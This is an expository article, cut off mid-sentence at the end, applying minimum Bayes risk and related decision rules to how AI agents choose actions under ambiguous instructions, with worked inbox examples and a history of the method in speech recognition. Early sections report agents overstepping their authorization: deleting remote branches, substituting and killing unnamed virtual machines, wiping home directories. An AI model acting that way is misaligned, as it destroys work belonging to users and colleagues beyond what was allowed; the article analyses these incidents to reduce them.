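# Choosing agent actions under ambiguous instructions by expected loss

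## Ambiguous instructions and the minimum Bayes risk rule

A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or move a robot arm. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, so an instruction often has several possible readings, each a specific thing the user may have meant. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) is a rule from statistical decision theory for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. For each option, it averages how bad the option would be under every reading, weighted by how probable the readings are, and it selects the option with the lowest average. Engineers have used MBR for decades to choose transcripts in speech recognition and sentences in machine translation, but whether it could also be used to choose an agent's actions is a newer question.

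Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an error of this kind. A user asked an agent running a Claude model to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. Local ones are on the user's machine, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

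Anthropic attributes the incident partly to ambiguity, calling the request vague and the instruction misinterpreted. It also blames overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended. The two causes are hard to separate, since an agent that had noticed the second reading might still have gone ahead. The example is adapted from an internal incident log, so details may differ from the original event. Such wording is common. OpenAI warned in its safety notes for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide operations that lose data.

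Many destructive errors involve no ambiguity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. When the agent could not find those names, it substituted three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed uncommitted work. No reading of the instruction allowed this. The Decoder reported other cases in which the same model wiped users' home directories while trying to overwrite a variable for temporary files, which is an execution error. Weighing different readings of the instructions would not have prevented either kind of error.

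### Ambiguity, missing detail and misheard words

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of instructions to robots, defines an instruction as ambiguous when it has several admissible readings that lead to different robot actions. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt. The difference in actions matters because the agent has nothing to decide if every reading leads to the same action.

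Underspecification means that a detail is missing. Anthropic's log has an example here too: a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognize when not to act, has separate categories for a missing parameter and an ambiguous action. The distinction isn't sharp in practice. If the missing detail can take only a few values, as with the bolts or the jobs on a cluster, each value gives one reading of the instruction, and the agent can weigh the readings. If the detail is open-ended, such as the address of an unnamed recipient, no short list is likely to contain the right value, and the agent has to look it up or ask.

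A recognition error arises earlier, when the agent processes the audio. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a voice agent that mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and sends a parcel to the wrong address. The user's instruction was unambiguous and complete. The uncertainty is about which words the user spoke, so the candidates are transcripts. A voice assistant can have both problems at once, with several possible transcripts and several readings of each.

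### The most probable hypothesis and the least costly choice

A hypothesis is any candidate that a system produces, such as a transcript, a translation, a program or a reading of an instruction. An n-best list holds the N hypotheses that the system ranks highest, or N samples from it, usually with scores. Let x be what the system observes, such as a recording, or an instruction together with the files it refers to. The posterior probability P(h | x) is the probability of hypothesis h given x. The term "posterior" is slightly loose for neural networks. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, call it a historical accident, since translation models produce this distribution directly, with no prior to update.

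The maximum a posteriori (MAP) rule chooses the most probable hypothesis:

h* = argmaxₕ P(h | x)

The MBR rule needs one more ingredient, a loss L(a, h), which is a number for how bad choice a is if h is the true hypothesis. For each choice, the rule multiplies the loss under every hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability and adds up the products. The total is the expected loss, or Bayes risk, and the rule takes the choice with the lowest:

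a* = argminₐ Σₕ P(h | x) L(a, h)

Many papers write the same rule with a utility to maximize in place of a loss to minimize.

MAP is the special case of MBR in which the choices are the hypotheses themselves and the loss is 0 for picking the true one and 1 for picking any other. The expected loss of choice a is then the total probability of the other hypotheses, 1 − P(a | x). Minimizing this loss means maximizing P(a | x), which is the MAP rule. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove the result for answers from language models and note that the remaining risk equals the probability outside the top answer.

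An agent that acts on the most probable reading therefore implicitly uses a loss function in which all mistakes are equally bad. In the branch example, deleting a colleague's work would count as being as bad as leaving a stale branch in place.

### From string distance to consequences

Using MBR for agents requires changing what L measures. In speech and translation, the system outputs one hypothesis from a set of possible strings, and the loss is the distance between that string and the one that might be correct. In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, Kumar and Byrne built losses that compare one piece of language with another, using word strings, alignments between the words of the two languages, and parse trees. Eikema and Aziz describe the MBR output as the translation closest to all the other probable translations.

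Similarity of wording is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake will do. "Delete the local branches" and "delete the remote branches" differ by one word, so a loss that counts word errors is one whichever is mistaken for the other. But if the agent deletes only the local branches when the user also wanted the remote ones deleted, the user just has to ask again. Deleting remote branches when the user meant only local ones can destroy other people's work. A loss is asymmetric if it is higher for mistaking A for B than for mistaking B for A, and losses for agents will usually be asymmetric.

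Tomov and colleagues map each response to a structure suited to the task, such as a set of answers, and measure the loss on these structures. This brings the loss closer to the consequences than comparing strings does. If wrongly including an item is as bad as wrongly leaving it out, the best set contains every item with a probability of at least one half. This set may match none of the sampled responses. The same reasoning applies to choosing a set of branches to delete. Suppose that wrongly deleting a branch is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it, and let p be the probability that the user wants it gone. The expected loss is 9(1 − p) for deleting and p for keeping, so the agent should delete only if p exceeds 0.9.

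An agent's actions and the user's possible meanings are also different sets. Some actions, such as asking a question or refusing, correspond to no reading at all. Derner's loss matrix for robots makes this explicit:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The columns here are conditions that an instruction may be in, so Derner uses the rule to decide whether the robot should act, without weighing one type of bolt against another. The arithmetic would be the same if the columns were possible readings of the instruction. If an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, executing it has an expected loss of 20(1 − p) and asking has an expected loss of p + 2(1 − p). Executing is better only when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction is instead either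 clear or ambiguous, the threshold drops to 5/6, or about 83%. A MAP rule would execute in both cases whenever p is above 50%.

The worth of a clarifying question, meaning a question to the user that costs time or attention and may reveal the intended reading, follows from the same quantities. An agent that acts now accepts the lowest expected loss available under uncertainty. An agent that knew the true reading could choose the best action for that reading every time. The gap between the two is the expected regret of acting now, and a question that settles the matter pays for itself when it costs less than that gap. Latif and colleagues derive a threshold from this comparison for voice agents. Let G be the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one and κ the effort that a question demands of the user. With probability p of being right, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)C and asking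 is worth G − κ. The agent should act only if

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

When κ is 1 and G is 4, the threshold is 90% if a wrong action causes a loss of 6, and 99% if the loss is 96. The derivation assumes that asking the question resolves the uncertainty. Latif and colleagues point out that users mishear questions and answer vaguely, which makes asking less useful than the formula implies.

People seem to behave in roughly this way. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) modelled the choice between acting and asking by expected regret and tested the model in two experiments. Participants tended to seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. An agent that asks about every ambiguity, however trivial, would depart from that habit as much as one that never asks.

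### Samples in place of a posterior

The sum in the MBR formula runs over all hypotheses, but a language model can produce far too many strings to list. The usual remedy is to run the model N times on the same input, drawing each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. The average loss of a choice over these N samples then estimates its expected loss. Eikema and Aziz show that this estimate is unbiased for any N, whereas estimates from the k-best lists that earlier systems took from beam search (a procedure that searches for high-probability outputs) are biased.

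Counting identical strings does not work, though. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found that 1,000 sampled translations of one sentence were often all different, so their frequencies could not be used to rank them. Sampled translations can still be compared by distance. An empty output, for instance, scores badly because it resembles none of the others. With an agent, the natural step is to group samples by meaning. A program could have the model restate "clean up old branches" many times, group the restatements that call for the same action, and use each group's share of the samples as the probability of that reading. Tomov and colleagues estimate the distribution over their task structures by this kind of counting.

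Small samples are dangerous when a rare reading carries a large loss. If a reading has a true probability of 5%, ten independent samples will miss it about 60% of the time, and fifty will miss it about 8% of the time. A reading that never appears in the sample gets a probability of zero, so its loss is left out of the sum, however large it is. Derner notes that a vote over ten samples is often unanimous, and therefore combines the vote with graded scores of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

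### Four questions for any use of the rule

In translation, developers can base the loss on an existing quality metric. No metric exists for the harm of deleting the wrong branch, so a person has to choose the numbers, and Derner says explicitly that the values in the matrix reflect a preference. Derner tests losses from 5 to 100 for an unsafe execution. Over that range, the threshold for executing an instruction that is either clear or unsafe rises from a 75% to a 99% probability that it is clear. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for Bayesian decision-making in the software layer that directs agents, would treat the losses as uncertain too and update them from feedback.

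Coverage is the chance that the true reading is among the listed hypotheses. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes a coverage limit in a type of speech recognizer, where MBR over an n-best list can only reweight candidates within what the acoustic model has already learned. An agent whose list omits "local branches only" cannot assign that reading a loss. It will also see less reason to ask for clarification, because the remaining readings agree more than the full set would.

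MBR depends on calibration, meaning that readings given 80% probability turn out to be right about 80% of the time. MAP requires only that the hypotheses be ranked correctly, but MBR also uses the size of the probabilities. With a threshold of 95%, the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 decides whether the agent acts. Papamarkou and colleagues warn against reading such numbers directly off a language model's word probabilities, because a model can be nearly certain of its next word while the system remains uncertain about what the task requires, or the reverse.

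An obvious alternative to the rule is a prompt that states the penalty for each mistake and lets the model decide. Derner cites earlier studies in which stating penalties either barely changed how often models abstained or changed it in the right direction but by much less than was optimal. These results favour computing the decision outside the model, but they do not establish that the computed decision is better in practice. Papamarkou and colleagues, who support the approach, acknowledge that there is limited evidence that agents run by prompting alone perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities, especially on short, low-stakes tasks where errors are easy to correct.

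## A worked example: "clean up my inbox" under several decision rules

Suppose that a user tells an email agent to "clean up my inbox". In this constructed case the instruction has three readings. The user may want the agent to delete old mail (D), to archive it (A), which takes it out of the inbox but keeps it, or to unsubscribe from mailing lists (U). The agent can act on any of these readings or ask which one is right. The losses are hypothetical:

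| Action | User meant D | User meant A | User meant U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Archive | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Unsubscribe | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Deleting by mistake has a loss of 100 because the agent permanently erases mail that the user wanted to keep. Archiving has a loss of 5 if the user meant D, because the user then has to delete the mail by hand, and 6 if the user meant U, because the newsletters keep coming. Unsubscribing by mistake leaves the inbox as full as before, and the user has to rejoin any lists worth having. Asking a question has a loss of 4 whatever the user answers, assuming the answer settles what the user meant.

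### A probable reading that the agent should not act on

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.70 to D, 0.25 to A and 0.05 to U. Deleting is wrong 30% of the time, with a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 30. The expected loss of archiving is 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.8. The expected loss is 7.6 for unsubscribing and 4 for asking. Under the MAP rule the agent deletes, because D is the most probable reading, while under the MBR rule it archives, because archiving has the lowest expected loss, even though the user probably didn't mean that.

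In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) treats this kind of choice as the essence of cost-sensitive decision-making. His example is a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Archiving beats asking by only 0.2, so the agent would ask if the loss from asking were 3.5. Deleting is much worse, and would become the best action only if the loss from a wrong deletion were less than about 13.

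Now suppose the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The expected losses become 3 for deleting, 4.91 for archiving, 7.92 for unsubscribing and 4 for asking, so MBR selects deleting. MBR can therefore select a dangerous action, here one with a 3% chance of losing 100, to save the user a question.

### When to archive, ask or delete

The boundaries are easiest to see with D and A as the only readings. Let p be the probability of D. Unsubscribing drops out, since it now costs 8 either way and asking costs 4. The other expected losses are:

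- delete: 100(1 − p)
- archive: 5p
- ask: 4

Archiving has a lower expected loss than asking when 5p < 4, or p < 0.80. Deleting has a lower expected loss than asking when 100(1 − p) < 4, or p > 0.96. Between 0.80 and 0.96, the agent should ask.

If the agent could not ask, it would switch from archiving to deleting at p = 100/105, or about 0.952. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this standard threshold for classifiers with unequal error costs as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Here, a wrong deletion is the false positive. A question is worth most at this threshold, where both actions have an expected loss of 4.76, even though the agent is about 95% sure of what the user meant. An agent that asked when it was least sure would instead ask at p = 0.50, where it should simply archive, at an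 expected loss of 2.5.

The deletion boundary depends on the loss L of a wrong deletion, through the formula 1 − 4/L:

| Loss of a wrong deletion | Archive | Ask | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | p below 0.80 | never better | p above 0.80 |
| 100 | p below 0.80 | p from 0.80 to 0.96 | p above 0.96 |
| 1,000 | p below 0.80 | p from 0.80 to 0.996 | p above 0.996 |

The boundary between archiving and asking stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the loss of 4 for asking and the loss of 5 for archiving mail the user wanted gone. When L is 20, all three actions tie at 0.80, and there is no longer a range where asking is best. However large L becomes, asking is never worthwhile if its loss is 5 or more, because the loss from archiving is never more than 5, so a safe, low-loss fallback removes much of the need to ask.

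Statisticians call the option of declining to decide the reject option. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the optimum rule for a recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a form of the rule that assigns a loss of 1 to an error and λ to a refusal, so the system should answer only when its most probable class has a probability of at least 1 − λ. Dividing the inbox losses by 100 gives λ = 0.04 and therefore the same 0.96 threshold for deletion.

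But Chow's rule assumes that all errors carry the same loss. If wrongly archiving also had a loss of 100, the agent would have to ask whenever p was between 0.04 and 0.96. With the losses in the table, it can archive when A's probability is only 0.20. The rule also needs accurate probability estimates, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates contained significant errors.

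*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a similar threshold for an agent that can either finish a task locally or escalate it to a more capable helper. At the last step, the agent should escalate if it puts its own chance of being right below q − γ/L, where q is the helper's chance of being right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from an error. With a perfect helper (q = 1), γ = 4 and L = 100, the threshold is again 0.96. It is higher earlier in the task, because finishing locally then includes the cost of the remaining steps.

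### Rules that look at the worst outcomes

The minimax rule ignores probabilities and picks the action with the smallest maximum loss. The maximum loss is 100 for deleting, 6 for archiving, 8 for unsubscribing and 4 for asking, so an agent using this rule asks. It would still ask even if D had a probability of 0.9999, as long as the other readings remained on the list.

An action's regret under a reading is its loss minus the lowest loss any action has under that reading. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. In the inbox table, every reading has an action with zero loss, so regret equals loss and minimax regret must agree with minimax loss.

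Minimax and minimax regret can disagree when some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a user who meant U suffers a further loss of 10 whatever the agent does, perhaps because the mailing lists have already sold the user's address. The maximum loss is now 10 for unsubscribing and 14 for asking, so minimax selects unsubscribing. Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable 10 and still selects asking. MBR's choice also stays the same, because the extra loss raises every action's expected loss by the same amount. This counts against minimax as a rule for agents, because a harm the agent cannot affect can change what it does.

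Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the maximum. It is the mean loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. A related measure, value at risk, is a percentile of the loss. At probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the four measures are:

| Action | Expected loss | 95th-percentile loss | Mean of worst 5% | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 3 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
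| Archive | 4.91 | 5 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Unsubscribe | 7.92 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ask | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Deletion goes wrong in 3% of cases, so its worst 5% consists of three percentage points with a loss of 100 and two with a loss of 0, for an average of 300/5 = 60. For archiving, the worst 5% has one point at 6 and four at 5, for an average of 5.2. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that calculating CVaR sometimes requires splitting a block of cases with the same loss, as here. Averaging only the losses beyond the percentile would give 6 for archiving instead of the correct CVaR of 5.2.

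The agent asks the user if it chooses by CVaR, but it would delete if it chose by the 95th percentile of loss, known as value at risk. More than 95% of deletions turn out well, and the percentile ignores how bad the rest are, so deletion would still score 0 even if a mistake meant a loss of a million. A limit on value at risk is therefore a poor safeguard against rare, severe errors.

### Does a correct loss make tail rules unnecessary?

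The case for tail-sensitive rules such as CVaR is that an average can hide a rare disaster. A 3% chance of losing years of mail has a lower expected loss than asking a question only because the other 97% of cases have no loss. One objection is that these rules block useful work, and the inbox example supports it. With only D and A on the list, an agent that minimizes CVaR over the worst 5% deletes only when p is above 0.998, archives only when p is at most 0.04, and asks in between. It stops archiving above 0.04 because the worst 5% then contains enough cases with a loss of 5 to make asking the better choice. Most of the extra questions prevent only the minor inconvenience of deleting some archived mail by hand.

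A deeper objection is that a correct loss already includes the severity of the harm. Consider 1,000 requests for which D has a probability of 0.97. Deleting every time leads to about 30 wrong deletions, for a total loss of 3,000. Asking every time gives a total loss of 4,000. Someone who still prefers 1,000 questions to 30 wrong deletions must think that a wrong deletion has a loss of more than 133, and should correct the table. CVaR makes this kind of correction implicitly. Its deletion threshold of 0.998 is what MBR would give if the loss for a wrong deletion were 2,000, twenty times the stated figure.

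Uncertainty about the loss does not justify the tail rule either. If the loss from a wrong deletion is equally likely to be 20 or 1,000, MBR can use the mean of 510, which gives a threshold of about 0.992.

This objection is strong, but it assumes that gains and losses can be added up across people. The company that runs the agent may see 1,000 requests and care about the total, but a user who loses their mail doesn't benefit from 970 other people avoiding a question. The objection also assumes that someone can specify the correct loss. People may find it easier to agree that an agent should destroy wanted mail in fewer than 1% of cases than to say how many questions would be as bad as one lost mailbox.

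Tail limits have some experimental support, though from a different problem, defending agents against attacks. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that limiting tail risk protected agents better than limiting average risk and did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, although tighter limits blocked more harmless steps.

Tail rules also rely on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may do worse than value at risk when a model describes extreme losses poorly. In the inbox example, if the estimated chance of a wrong deletion is off by one percentage point, the expected loss of deleting changes by 1 but its CVaR changes by 20.

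A combined rule avoids much of the trouble. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent proceeds only if the expected loss is no higher than a set limit or the loss from abstaining, and the probability of a loss above that limit stays under a cap. Let the limit be 10 and the cap 1%, and let abstaining mean asking. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, archiving passes because its expected loss is 3.8 and its loss never exceeds 6. With 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, deleting fails because it has a 3% chance of a loss of 100, and the agent asks. If D and A were the only possibilities, the agent would archive when the probability of D is below 0.80, ask from there up to 0.99, and delete from 0.99. This rule protects the mail without producing questions about minor mistakes, so it suits an agent better than CVaR applied to every action, though someone still has to choose the limit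 and the cap.

### Setting the loss

Only the ratios between losses matter for MBR because, as Elkan points out, multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged. A designer can therefore measure each loss in needless questions. In the inbox table, one wrong deletion is as bad as 25 needless questions, a judgment that a user can agree or disagree with.

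All the losses under a given reading must be measured from the same starting point. Elkan criticizes a published table for bank loans that assigns a loss of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money in both cases, so Elkan argues that it should have the same cost in both. The bank would lend to the same customers under either version, because the mistake shifts the losses of both actions by the same amount for any one type of customer. But the totals are wrong, which matters when someone adds up losses to compare two systems. Decisions go wrong when a designer counts a missed benefit as a loss for one action but omits it from another under the same reading.

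Reversibility probably matters most for an agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that two runs with the same chance of failure can differ greatly in their need for intervention, since closing the wrong file is easy to undo but an email to the wrong person may be impossible to recall. How soon someone notices the mistake also matters. Suppose the agent moves mail to a trash folder instead of erasing it. A wrong deletion then has a loss of 10 if the user notices in time to restore the mail, and 100 otherwise. If the user notices in time in nine cases out of ten, the expected loss from a wrong deletion is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, low enough that the agent never needs to ask. If the user notices in time in only half of the cases, the expected loss is 55, and asking is best for p between 0.80 and about 0.93.

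Changing the action in this way may help more than refining the probabilities. The order of steps matters too. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a traveller's flight and only then find that no suitable replacement exists. Checking for available seats first would have made the cancellation far less risky.

The loss should also grow with the scope of the action. Deleting ten newsletters and deleting ten years of correspondence cannot both have a loss of 100. Elkan gives a table of payoffs for card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses it $20 if not. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it exceeds about 4%. An email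 agent could likewise compute the loss from the number, age and senders of the messages it is about to delete.

Harm to other people needs a separate entry. A user may accept a risk to their own mail, but not on behalf of colleagues who rely on a shared mailbox. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's loss as a weighted sum of error, harm and operating cost, with weights that depend on where the agent is in use. This separates harm from error, but a single weight for harm does not distinguish harm to the user from harm to others. A designer could add a term for third parties and give it a minimum that the user cannot lower. If this raised the loss of a wrong deletion to 1,000, the agent would need a probability above 0.996 that the deletion was right before deleting without asking.

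The cost of asking can vary, as can the cost of a mistake, although *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that researchers typically treat the cost of rejection as constant. If a question costs 2 instead of 4, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.40 and 0.98. If it costs 5, the agent should never ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), which studies several agents that share one person's attention, splits the cost into the interruption when a question arrives, the time spent answering it and the delay to the task. An agent with other work to do can ask early, because it keeps working while it waits. But an agent that asks a question it could have answered by searching old records may hold up another agent that has no alternative to asking. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these effects cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average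 compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Who should choose the numbers is partly a practical matter. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that estimated the probability that a user reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It used the values of acting, asking and doing nothing to compute a probability threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that the right thresholds depend on the circumstances, since an unwanted action is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task. LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it could not identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user do the rest, much as the inbox agent archives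 mail it might otherwise delete.

Thresholds are easier to state than losses, and each one implies a loss. Suppose a user assigns a loss of 4 to being asked a question and lets the agent delete without asking once it is 99% sure. That user is treating a wrong deletion as a loss of 400, equivalent to 100 questions. The agent can show the user that figure before adopting the threshold. For a shared mailbox, the organization that owns it is better placed than any one user to decide whether 400 is high enough.

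## Speech recognition: choosing the transcript with the fewest expected word errors

Developers of speech recognizers already agree on a loss, so they don't have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, as an agent's developers must weigh needless questions against a lost mailbox. They count word errors, which are the fewest word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the transcript into what the speaker said. This count is called the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. The word error rate is the total count over a test set divided by the number of words spoken. The sentence error rate is the share of utterances with at least one wrong word.

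The MAP rule minimizes the expected sentence error rate, so a transcript with one wrong word counts as much as a transcript with many. Developers of speech recognizers still used the rule because they assumed that reducing sentence errors would also reduce word errors.

### Rescoring a list of transcripts

Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, replaced the MAP rule with MBR over an N-best list, using word errors as the loss. Their method converts the scores of the listed transcripts into probabilities that add up to 1, then selects the transcript with the fewest expected word errors. It improved recognition on two collections of spontaneous speech.

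Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000), in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, give an example with ten transcripts of one short utterance:

| Transcript | Probability | Expected correct words |
|---|---|---|
| I DO INSIDE | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| I DO FINE | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| BY DOING FINE | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| BY DOING WELL | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| BY DOING SIGHT | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| BY DOING BYE | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| BY DOING THOUGHT | 0.05 | 0.99 |
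| I DOING FINE | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| I DON'T BUY | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| BY DOING FUN | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The last column adds up the probabilities of the three words. The six transcripts that begin with BY have a total probability of 0.45, while the four that begin with I have 0.34. DOING has 0.49 and FINE has 0.28, so "BY DOING FINE" has an expected 1.22 correct words. "I DO INSIDE" is the most probable transcript, but the other transcripts add little probability to its words, so its expected number of correct words is 0.79. The ten probabilities add up to 0.79. If the program scales them to sum to 1, "BY DOING FINE" has an expected 1.46 word errors and "I DO INSIDE" has 2.

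The speaker said "I'm doing fine", which is not on the list. The MAP choice, "I do inside", gets all three words wrong, and the MBR choice, "by doing fine", gets one wrong. The MBR choice is clearly better for someone correcting the transcript by hand, but it may be just as useless to an agent that has to act on the sentence.

The calculation compares every transcript with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of transcripts. Mangu and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the program drops a transcript as soon as its running total exceeds the lowest total so far. With this shortcut, a 400 MHz Pentium II processed lists of 300 transcripts in about a tenth of the duration of the speech. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination* (Xu, Povey and colleagues, 2010) reports that the winner in the original experiments was generally among the ten most probable transcripts.

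The method can also use losses other than word errors. In *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, Goel and Byrne (1999) matched the loss to the performance measure for the task, such as the word error rate or the F-measure, which balances wrongly included items against missed ones. In their longer paper, *Minimum Bayes-Risk Automatic Speech Recognition* (2000), they applied this to tagging names in recognized speech, where a loss based on the tagging score improved the tagging. This is closer to what an agent needs, because the loss describes how well a later program can use the transcript.

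In the same line of work, *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) distinguishes two sets of transcripts that an N-best list combines. The hypothesis space contains the transcripts the recognizer may output, and the evidence space contains those over which it averages the loss. For an agent, the hypothesis space corresponds to the available actions and the evidence space to the user's possible meanings.

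### From lists to lattices

An N-best list covers a smaller share of the possible transcripts as utterances get longer. If ten words each have two plausible versions, there are 1,024 possible transcripts. A word lattice stores transcripts more compactly, as a network in which each path from start to end is a transcript and many paths share the same words. The 2,427 lattices in one of Mangu and colleagues' test sets contained about 10⁸¹ paths in total.

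Comparing all those paths in pairs is impossible, so Mangu and colleagues changed the distance slightly to make the problem easy. Their program first removes words with a probability below 0.001. It then merges copies of the same word that overlap in time, adding their probabilities. Finally, it groups different words that compete for the same place, favouring probable words that sound alike, until all the groups are in a single order. The result is a confusion network, a row of slots that each hold a few alternative words and their probabilities. A slot may also hold an empty word, for the possibility that the speaker said nothing there.

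Choosing the most probable entry in every slot gives the transcript with the fewest expected word errors, as measured by this alignment. The alignment can overstate the distance between two transcripts because it fits all the transcripts into the same slots. In a sample of pairs, its count differed from the actual distance by only 0.15 errors per utterance on average. Removing improbable words at the start also helps the alignment, because otherwise a single unlikely path with BE before ME would prevent the program from treating the two words as alternatives for one slot.

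This shortcut works because word errors add up across slots. Goel and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss of a whole string is the sum of the losses of its segments, the recognizer can decide each segment separately. Cutting a lattice into more segments makes the search easier but distorts the edit distance more. The harm from misreading an instruction often cannot be divided this way. For example, mistaking "local" for "remote" matters far more after "delete" than after "list".

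Choosing slot by slot can also produce a transcript to which the recognizer assigns zero probability. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible strings: ABC with probability 0.4, ADX with 0.3 and ADY with 0.3. Choosing ABC gives an expected 1.2 word errors, and choosing ADX or ADY gives 1.1. MBR selects ADC, which has zero probability and so is certain to be wrong as a sentence, because it differs from each of the three strings by exactly one word and its expected number of errors is therefore 1.0. Such a compromise can suit an agent if it is a safe action, such as archiving mail, but a command pieced together from several readings may do something that matches none of them.

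### Fewer wrong words, more wrong sentences

Mangu and colleagues tested their method on telephone conversations from Switchboard and on radio and television programmes from Broadcast News. The Switchboard lists held up to 300 transcripts each.

| Method | Switchboard word error | Switchboard sentence error | Broadcast News word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 38.5% | 65.3% | 33.1% |
| MBR over an N-best list | 37.9% | 65.6% | 33.0% |
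| MBR over a lattice | 37.3% | 65.8% | 32.5% |

The Switchboard test set had about 18,000 words in 2,427 utterances. Moving from MAP to the lattice method therefore removed about 216 word errors and added about 12 utterances with at least one error. Both changes match the theory, since the lattice method accepts a lower chance of a perfect sentence to get fewer wrong words. It would be a worse choice than MAP for an agent that needs the whole command to be right.

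The lattice might have done better than the N-best list because it supplied better probabilities or because it offered more transcripts to choose from. To separate the two effects, Mangu and colleagues calculated the word probabilities from the lattice but let the program choose only from the N-best list. The word error rate was 37.6%, compared with 37.9% for the list alone and 37.3% for the full lattice, so about half of the lattice's extra gain came from better probabilities and half from the wider choice. Lengthening the list from 300 to 1,000 transcripts brought no significant improvement.

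The list gave almost no improvement on Broadcast News, where utterances averaged about 17 words, compared with 8 on Switchboard. Mangu and colleagues attribute this to the list's fixed length, which leaves out a larger share of the possible transcripts as utterances get longer. Word and sentence errors can also differ more in longer sentences, whereas the two measures are identical for a one-word utterance. Consistent with this, the lattice method cut the word error rate by 0.7 points on utterances of more than 25 words and by 0.3 points on the rest. The error rates for the two groups do not combine to give the published totals, so this split is only a rough guide.

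### Why the scores need rescaling

Recognizers of this period combined an acoustic model's score for how well the words fitted the recording with a language model's score for how plausible the words were. The acoustic model divided the recording into short frames and treated neighbouring frames as independent evidence, although they are strongly related. It therefore counted much the same evidence repeatedly, which made its scores far too extreme. Developers compensated by multiplying the logarithm of the language model score by a constant, which was 12 in Mangu and colleagues' Switchboard system.

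That correction is enough for MAP, which needs only the right order. Ehling, Zens and Ney (2007), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for BLEU*, make the same point about translation: multiplying all the log scores by one positive number never changes the MAP choice, but it changes the probabilities that MBR adds up. Mangu and colleagues got the best results by leaving the language model score as it was and dividing the acoustic score by 12. Apart from a term for pronunciation, their formula is

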